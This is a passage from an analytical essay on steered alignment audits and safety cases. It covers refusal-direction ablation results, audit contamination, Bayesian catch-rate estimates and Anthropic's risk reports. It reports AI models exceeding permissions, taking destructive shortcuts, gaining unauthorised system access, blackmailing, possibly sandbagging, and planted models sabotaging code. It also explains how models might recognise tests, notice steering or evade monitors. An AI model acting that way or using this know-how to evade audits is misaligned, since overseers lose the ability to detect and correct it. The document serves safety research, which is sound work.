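| Llama-2-7B, no further training | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal with p = 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% |
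| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal with p = 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% |

An auditor who kept using the original direction would conclude that DeepRefusal had made Llama-2-7B completely robust. Removing the new direction shows that the model's refusals still depended partly on one direction, which had moved. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern at p = 0.3, but at p = 0.5 removing either direction had little effect, so stronger training does not always leave a replacement that is easy to find. However, the model refused more harmless requests as p rose, from 20.0% at p = 0 to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

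Latent adversarial training gave Llama-3-8B almost no protection against either direction, although the model resisted several other attacks well. General robustness training may therefore have little effect on a steered audit, while training that targets the audit's own direction is much more likely to make it unreliable.

The two teams disagree about whether to recalculate the direction during training. Yu and colleagues recalculated it with good results, but when Xie and colleagues tried this, removing a direction after training still produced harmful responses 69–76% of the time.

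Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make refusal independent of any single direction. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing, removed it along with the directions from all earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse anyway. When they later removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful responses rose only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round.

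Their method also cut the average success rate of six prompt-based attacks to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that training with directions removed can make a model robust. However, the last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have led the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. A linear audit of such a model could run out of directions to suppress while a nonlinear mechanism was still active.

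### From refusal to evaluation awareness

None of these experiments steered evaluation awareness, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The difference between refusal and suspicion matters more than model size. A model that learns to refuse because of some other feature of a harmful request will usually still refuse in real use, because the request is harmful there too. But a model that learned to behave well because of another sign of testing would lose its reason to do so in real use, where such signs are absent.

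Ten independent mechanisms for refusal are better than one, but ten independent ways of suspecting a test would make a model harder to audit. If any one of them were enough to make the model behave well, a steered audit that suppressed one or two would find nothing wrong. The refusal experiments show that training can build substitutes for a suppressed direction, but they can't show which kind a model would build for suspicion, because any mechanism that produced a refusal counted as a success.

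Researchers could test this on a model deliberately trained to behave well only when it recognises a test. They would train it further while steering it with one vector, then measure its behaviour on prompts without the signs of testing it had learned to recognise. If it behaved well on those prompts, its good behaviour would no longer depend on recognising a test, but if it behaved well only in the steered tests, its good behaviour would depend on something about the steered tests instead.

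The risk that training moves the dependence elsewhere could grow with capability, because a model that recognises tests from more clues has more substitutes it could come to depend on. This is an extrapolation, and comparing the refusal experiments can't test it because they used different models and methods.

### Whether to train under steering at all

There is a reasonable case for training on steered runs. Developers want models whose good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test, and this training rewards good behaviour when suspicion is suppressed. Steering also brings out misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. In the toy model, steered runs contain almost six times as many misdeeds to correct as unsteered ones. Coalson and Hong's results suggest that, at least for refusal, such training can protect against attacks it never included.

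The argument against training on steered evaluations is that a low rate of misbehavior under steering would no longer be independent evidence, since it might show only that the training had lowered the rate it targeted. This concern also applies outside steering, since other studies have found that training a model against a monitor of its activations can teach it to evade that monitor.

Both arguments can be right about the same model, because training could improve its behaviour while making the test that might confirm the improvement useless. A developer with several effective and dissimilar vectors could train with some and audit with the rest. If only one vector is effective, it is currently better used for auditing. Training against it would certainly end its independence as a test, and nobody has yet shown that such training would make a model's behaviour depend less on whether it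 suspects it is being tested.

### Anthropic's rules for Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports that it did not train Mythos Preview directly on its alignment audits or against its training and deployment monitors, and did not build close copies of its alignment evaluations for training. When an audit or real use reveals a problem, the company builds a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem and uses it to try out fixes. The training data for the fixes comes from a third source. Anthropic compares this to dividing data into training, validation and test sets, with the audits as the test set.

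Anthropic's fixes for blackmail, for example, took several months to develop and used training data very different from the blackmail evaluation. The company has left some other problems alone, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hadn't studied the causes enough to justify a fix. After early internal users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training environments that penalised such behaviour. It says it deliberately made them unlike its evaluations and didn't iterate against any evaluation while building them.

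Anthropic judges the risk that contamination or overfitting has distorted its alignment evaluations to be low. Its rules are well suited to preventing direct training on the evaluations, but they only reduce the influence of repeated fixes, because the company still uses audit findings to choose which problems to work on. This influence can also build up across models. Anthropic reused the Testing vs. Conversation vector from model to model, so results from one could affect the training of the next. Anthropic discusses contamination for alignment audits as a group and sets no separate rule for steering vectors.

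Anthropic also discloses two exceptions to its policy of not training against a model's written reasoning or against monitors that read its activations. Some fine-tuning data drawn from earlier models' transcripts had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. A technical error also gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, mostly in computer-use and office tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6, one of the models with a published steered audit. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Rewards that depend on written reasoning could teach a model to mention its suspicions of being tested less often while still having them.

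### Keeping some vectors in reserve

A held-out vector is one that the developer never uses for training, selection or fixes. It is useful only if it differs enough from the vectors already used. If training has cut a model's dependence on one direction, only the part of the held-out vector perpendicular to that direction can still reveal anything. That part is a fraction √(1 − c²) of the vector's length, where c is the cosine between the vector and the direction, so it is 44% when c is 0.9 and 87% when c is 0.5.

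The held-out vector must also change the model's behaviour on its own. Of the four vectors in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, only Testing vs. Conversation had much effect. If Anthropic had trained against that one, the other three would have been poor replacements. An auditor should therefore test each held-out vector before any training under steering.

Research on refusal suggests that vectors with similar labels can capture different things. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions built from individual kinds of refusal transferred poorly to other kinds, while a direction built from a mixture worked broadly. If evaluation awareness has the same structure, vectors built from narrow sets of tests would be more independent of one another, but each would suppress less of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A broad vector would suppress more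 of it, but training against that vector would probably make the others less effective too.

If the developer calculated a vector from an earlier checkpoint, before any contaminated training, that training cannot have shaped the vector. But the model's representations may have changed since. In tests by Xie and colleagues, ordinary refusal training was enough to make the original direction misleading for Llama-2-7B. Removing that direction produced harmful responses 20.7% of the time, while removing a newly calculated one produced them 73.3% of the time. A low misbehaviour rate with an old vector may therefore mean only that the vector is out of date.

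Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, also compared vectors from different versions of Llama-2-7B. The version with latent adversarial training resisted the other versions' vectors slightly better than those versions did. When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, this version refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests and the original chat model refused 20.4%. The researchers conclude that the training made the model more vulnerable to its own vector, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

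An auditor should use both old and new vectors, and first check that the old one still separates test prompts from deployment prompts in the final model. If only the new vector increases misbehaviour, the model's behaviour probably now depends on the new direction rather than the old one. If neither does, real robustness is more likely, though both vectors could miss a nonlinear mechanism. The auditor should also build the new vector from new contrast prompts, because the model may have learned special responses to any in its training data.

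A ban on training with audit data would block the strongest route to resistance if it covered more than the steered runs. Anthropic fine-tunes new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so steered transcripts from one model's audit could end up in its successor's training data. The ban should therefore also cover those transcripts, the contrast prompts, the vectors and the graders' comments. Developers also need automatic checks on what enters training, because the reward-code error affected at least three of Anthropic's models. A ban on data wouldn't address selection or repeated fixes. For those, the developer can record each decision that a steered result influenced and replace the vectors and scenarios after a fixed number of such decisions.

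## How much weight steered results can carry in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writer starts with a broad claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe while the developer's staff use it to write code. The writer then divides this into narrower claims until each is small enough to check with a test, a measurement or a record of past use. For each division, the writer must explain why the narrower claims, if true, make the broader one true, and a reviewer who accepts all the evidence can still reject that explanation.

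A steered audit supports one step in a safety case, the inference from a model's good behaviour under test to its good behaviour in use. The model may have behaved well under test because it recognised the tests. A clean steered audit makes this explanation less likely, to the extent that the steering worked. It doesn't help if the tests left out the situation in which the model would misbehave, or if users give the model tools that the testers did not.

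### Steering in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, makes this kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6. The company's main concern is a model with coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. It makes three claims:

1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals of this kind.
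2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

Anthropic considers none of the claims sufficient on its own. Steering supports the third claim, as one of seven measures meant to make the tests more realistic or to draw on real behaviour. Other measures include using the real system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and filtering out unrealistic messages from the auditing model. Anthropic's argument depends on a set of evaluations, most of which it ran both with and without steering.

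The third claim also relies on the model's weaknesses. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had, and deleted files by accident. Anthropic reasons that a model this unreliable would probably have revealed a hidden goal somewhere in so many tests. This argument will weaken as models become more reliable, and the safety case will then depend more on steering and the other measures.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also tested whether the model could complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, the model succeeded 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. The rate is still low, but Mythos Preview can probably recognise these tests, so Anthropic could not rule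 out that it underperformed deliberately.

In the April assessment, Anthropic first estimates whether the model would attempt something harmful, then whether monitoring and security would stop it. Steering contributes to the first estimate, where the main defence against evaluation awareness is data from the model's early use inside the company. The model does real work there, so it can't do well just by recognising a test. But this work is less varied and less adversarial than the audits, and may not reveal what the model would do in an extreme situation. Anthropic relies on audits for those situations, and on steering as evidence that the model's good behaviour in the audits doesn't depend on recognising a test.

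Steering therefore matters most where Anthropic has the least other evidence. The company says the steered results provide "some evidence" against misbehaviour that appears only when a situation seems real, but that it has no direct evidence steering would reliably reveal it. It cites *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* as general support, but notes that nobody has shown those results apply to its own tests. It also didn't steer the model in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own code.

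Anthropic concludes that internal use and steering together make it unlikely that evaluation awareness has undermined its assessment. Its own account supports treating internal use as the main evidence and steering as secondary. The company hasn't measured how well steering works in that role.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit would catch a misaligned model. Suppose a developer thinks before the audit that there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned, and that a safe model passes the audit 95% of the time. If the audit catches 80% of misaligned models, the other 20% pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is

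(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%.

If the audit catches only 20% of misaligned models, the probability after a pass is

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.08 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 8.6%.

The table adds two other catch rates and the probability after a failure. A model fails if steering increases its misbehaviour but random vectors of the same length do not.

| Misaligned models the audit catches | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Probability of misalignment after a failure |
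|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

Failing even a weak audit can be useful evidence of misalignment. At a catch rate of 20%, a failure triples the probability of misalignment, while a pass lowers it only slightly. At 5%, the audit flags misaligned models no more often than safe ones, so neither result changes the probability. A developer who thinks catch rates of 80% and 20% are equally likely should use the average, 50%, which gives a 5.5% probability of misalignment after a pass.

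The figures for failures assume that only 5% of safe models fail, which may be too optimistic because random vectors can't rule out an overlap between the steering vector and refusal. If that overlap made half of all safe models fail, a failure at a catch rate of 80% would raise the probability of misalignment only to 15%. A pass would lower it to 4.3%, compared with 2.3% if only 5% of safe models failed.

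Investigators should therefore examine a failure before drawing any conclusion about the model. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic suggests asking two questions about a worrying audit transcript: whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave there as it did in the audit. It adds that choosing transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test is far from enough to settle the second question. With a steered transcript, investigators must also ask whether the model would behave that way without the steering vector. Similar behaviour in records of real use would be the best confirmation.

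### What lowers the catch rate

Even if steering works perfectly, an audit can miss a misaligned model. AISI points out that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's methods might not catch this. Such a model could fully believe a scenario was real and still behave well because it wasn't confident that sabotage would succeed. Anthropic found some evidence that Mythos Preview could not yet reliably pick good opportunities for covert action, but this weakness, like the model's others, may not last.

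A steered audit catches a strategic model only if five conditions hold: steering removes the relevant belief, the model doesn't notice the steering, it doesn't compensate for it, the scenario tempts the model, and the grader recognises what the model did. If each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the audit catches 0.9⁵, or 59%, of such models. A pass would then lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 4.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that an audit can be mediocre even when each condition is fairly reliable.

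More runs can make up for some of these failures. The strategic model in the earlier example noticed the steering in 97% of runs and misbehaved in 0.3% of all runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one instance of misbehavior is 26% in 100 runs and 95% in 1,000. The auditor would still have to tell one or two instances apart from those that random vectors might cause. More runs will not help, however, if steering misses the relevant belief in every run.

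### Why two clean results are not independent

Two clean results from running the same tests with and without steering may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each test catches 80% of misaligned models and passes 95% of safe ones. If the tests failed independently, only 4% of misaligned models would pass both, and two passes would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.5%.

But the tests use the same scenarios and often the same graders, and a model may respond to a clue that the steering doesn't suppress. Suppose that 15% of misaligned models pass both tests for a shared reason like this, and that the tests' errors on the rest are independent. If each test still catches 80% of misaligned models overall, 15.3% pass both. Two clean results then leave the probability of misalignment at 1.8%, only slightly below the 2.3% after one.

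The developer therefore needs to know the steered test's catch rate among misaligned models that have passed the ordinary test. In this example that rate is only 24%, although the steered test catches 80% of all misaligned models. Models that pass the ordinary test are more likely to be good at recognising tests or hiding their goals, and such models are harder to catch with steering. A developer that tries out a steered audit on models that misbehave openly will overestimate how much steering adds.

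Records of real use are more independent of steering, because a model can't look safe in them by recognising a scenario that a tester wrote. But some opportunities for harm may never come up, and a reviewer may miss the ones that do. Reading the model's activations is less independent, especially when the auditor uses the same readings to choose the steering vector and to check whether it worked.

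### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report gives several parallel arguments for some of its main claims. One is that severe, unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with the record of earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the expectation that such misalignment would have shown up in training, and the alignment assessment.

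As part of the last argument, Anthropic claims that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This is a good objection, because the catch rate depends only on how the audit performs on misaligned models. Anthropic's steered audits have mostly found modest effects, but a safe model would show modest effects whether or not the audit could catch a dangerous one.

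Parallel arguments offer less protection if they depend on the same assumption. The August report first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He notes that much of the evidence for it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Readings from natural language autoencoders give him some reassurance. A model able to defeat the steered audit might therefore also defeat the arguments meant to support it.

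Recent incidents have also cast doubt on how much Anthropic notices during its own testing. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to increased uncertainty after such incidents came to light.

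In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation while acting on real systems. It still acted when Anthropic changed the transcript to make clear the situation was real, so the belief may not have been decisive. But a steered audit would be badly suited to finding harm that a model does only because it mistakes real use for a test, since steering suppresses the belief that it is being tested.

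### Audits of models with planted misbehaviour

The direct way to estimate a catch rate is to train models to misbehave, give these "model organisms" to auditors, and count how many the auditors catch. The table lists the trials that Anthropic describes in its February and April reports.

| Planted misbehaviour | Auditor | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | Human investigators | 1 of 1 |
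| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told by its system prompt to behave oddly | Automated audit | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned through versions of its normal training | Automated audit | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to sabotage Anthropic | Human with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 |
| Model trained to add bugs to code only after repeated use of one memory file | Alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

The total is 15 of 19, or 79%. This is not a good estimate of how often an audit would catch a misaligned frontier model, and its closeness to the 80% in the example above is a coincidence. Most of the models were much weaker than current ones, and the Haiku trial was the only one in which Anthropic worked hard to make the misbehaviour difficult to find. The trials are also small, so catching 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

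The Sonnet 4 trial was also easier than a real audit because it had baseline models for comparison. The audit rated all four variants as less well aligned than their baselines, but an auditor checking a new model has no version of it that is known to be safe. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four variants. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. A strict audit would have failed the baselines too, so trials need to measure false alarms as carefully as detections. The Sonnet 4.5 trial included two benign models, and the auditors flagged neither.

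In the most recent trial, Anthropic trained a model to add bugs and flaws to code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, although Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Anthropic regards the result as consistent with its view that an assessment can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in its tests. Better steering would probably not have helped, because the trigger was a memory file and did not depend on whether the model suspected a test.

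These trials tested whole audits, and Anthropic's summaries of them don't give the number of models that steering helped to catch. A trial of steering itself would need models that behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides evidence from such a trial on an open model, but Anthropic's two reports include no equivalent for a Claude model.

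Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, similarly argued in 2026 that there is only weak evidence that current alignment assessments are reliable, although it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. These positions are compatible because the risk can be low for reasons that have little to do with the assessment, such as the model's limited ability to act covertly.

Earlier reviews had drawn a similar distinction. Anthropic (2025) had its own stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review a pilot risk report. Anthropic acknowledges that both endorsed the risk estimate but doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is more critical, concluding that this section of the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The section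 concerns AI systems speeding up research, so the finding doesn't apply directly to steered audits.

A safety case can reach a correct conclusion without supporting it well, and this matters most for the next model. If the conclusion was correct mainly because the earlier model was too limited to cause a catastrophe, the same argument could give the wrong answer for a more capable one.

Monitoring can't simply replace audits if they become less reliable. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways past Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use, and the monitor flagged about 0% of attacks that used the best human-devised strategy. It caught model-written attacks in 14 of 15 groups. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the monitor's weaknesses without being told about them, so monitoring, like the audits, depends partly on what the model can't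 do.

### When to renew or retire a steered audit

A developer can't assume that a steered audit deserves the same weight for each new model, because the same vector may work differently in each. Four kinds of evidence would justify continuing to count clean results, and the table compares them with what developers have published.

| Evidence for each new model | What developers have published |
|---|---|
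| The audit catches planted misbehaviour that depends on recognising tests | Anthropic has published trials of whole audits, without a separate catch rate for steering |
| The model rarely notices the audit's own vectors | Anthropic has tested Claude models up to Opus 4.1 for detection, mostly with ordinary concepts |
| Suspicion fell during the steered runs | Anthropic has published internal measurements for Opus 4.6 |
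| A stated condition for retiring the audit | No developer appears to have published one |

Planted models are the most important because they test the whole chain from the vector to the grader. A developer should build them from the new model where possible and keep only those that pass the unsteered test, since steering needs to catch those. Some should recognise tests from clues the developer did not use to build the vector, and others should know how steered audits work. The auditors should also receive safe models, without being told which models are safe, to measure false alarms.

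A developer can decide in advance how many planted misaligned models an audit must catch. If a pass counts only when it at least halves the odds of misalignment, and safe models pass 95% of the time, the audit must catch at least 52.5% of misaligned models. Catching five planted models out of five would show this with 95% confidence. Showing a catch rate of at least 80% would take 14 out of 14, or 21 out of 22 if the audit missed one. These numbers assume that the planted models differ in how they recognise tests and hide their behaviour. Fourteen models made by the same method might all be caught or missed together, in which case they would provide little more evidence than one model.

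Results from planted models apply to a real model only if steering affects both in the same way. Auditors can partly check this by measuring steering detection and suspicion in both, using the audit's own vectors and settings. If the planted models rarely detect the steering and the real one often does, the catch rate measured on the planted models does not apply to the real one.

The retirement condition should state what results would make the developer stop counting a pass. For example, the catch rate might fall below the required level, the model might often detect the vectors or remain suspicious under steering, or steered transcripts might turn up in the training data. Mowshowitz argues for honouring safety thresholds set in advance, even when crossing one seems harmless, because developers rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions. The same risk applies here because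 the team that has to retire an audit may also need its clean result to finish the safety case.

If any of these conditions is met, the developer should remove the clean result from the safety case but can keep running the audit, because a failure may still be a useful warning.
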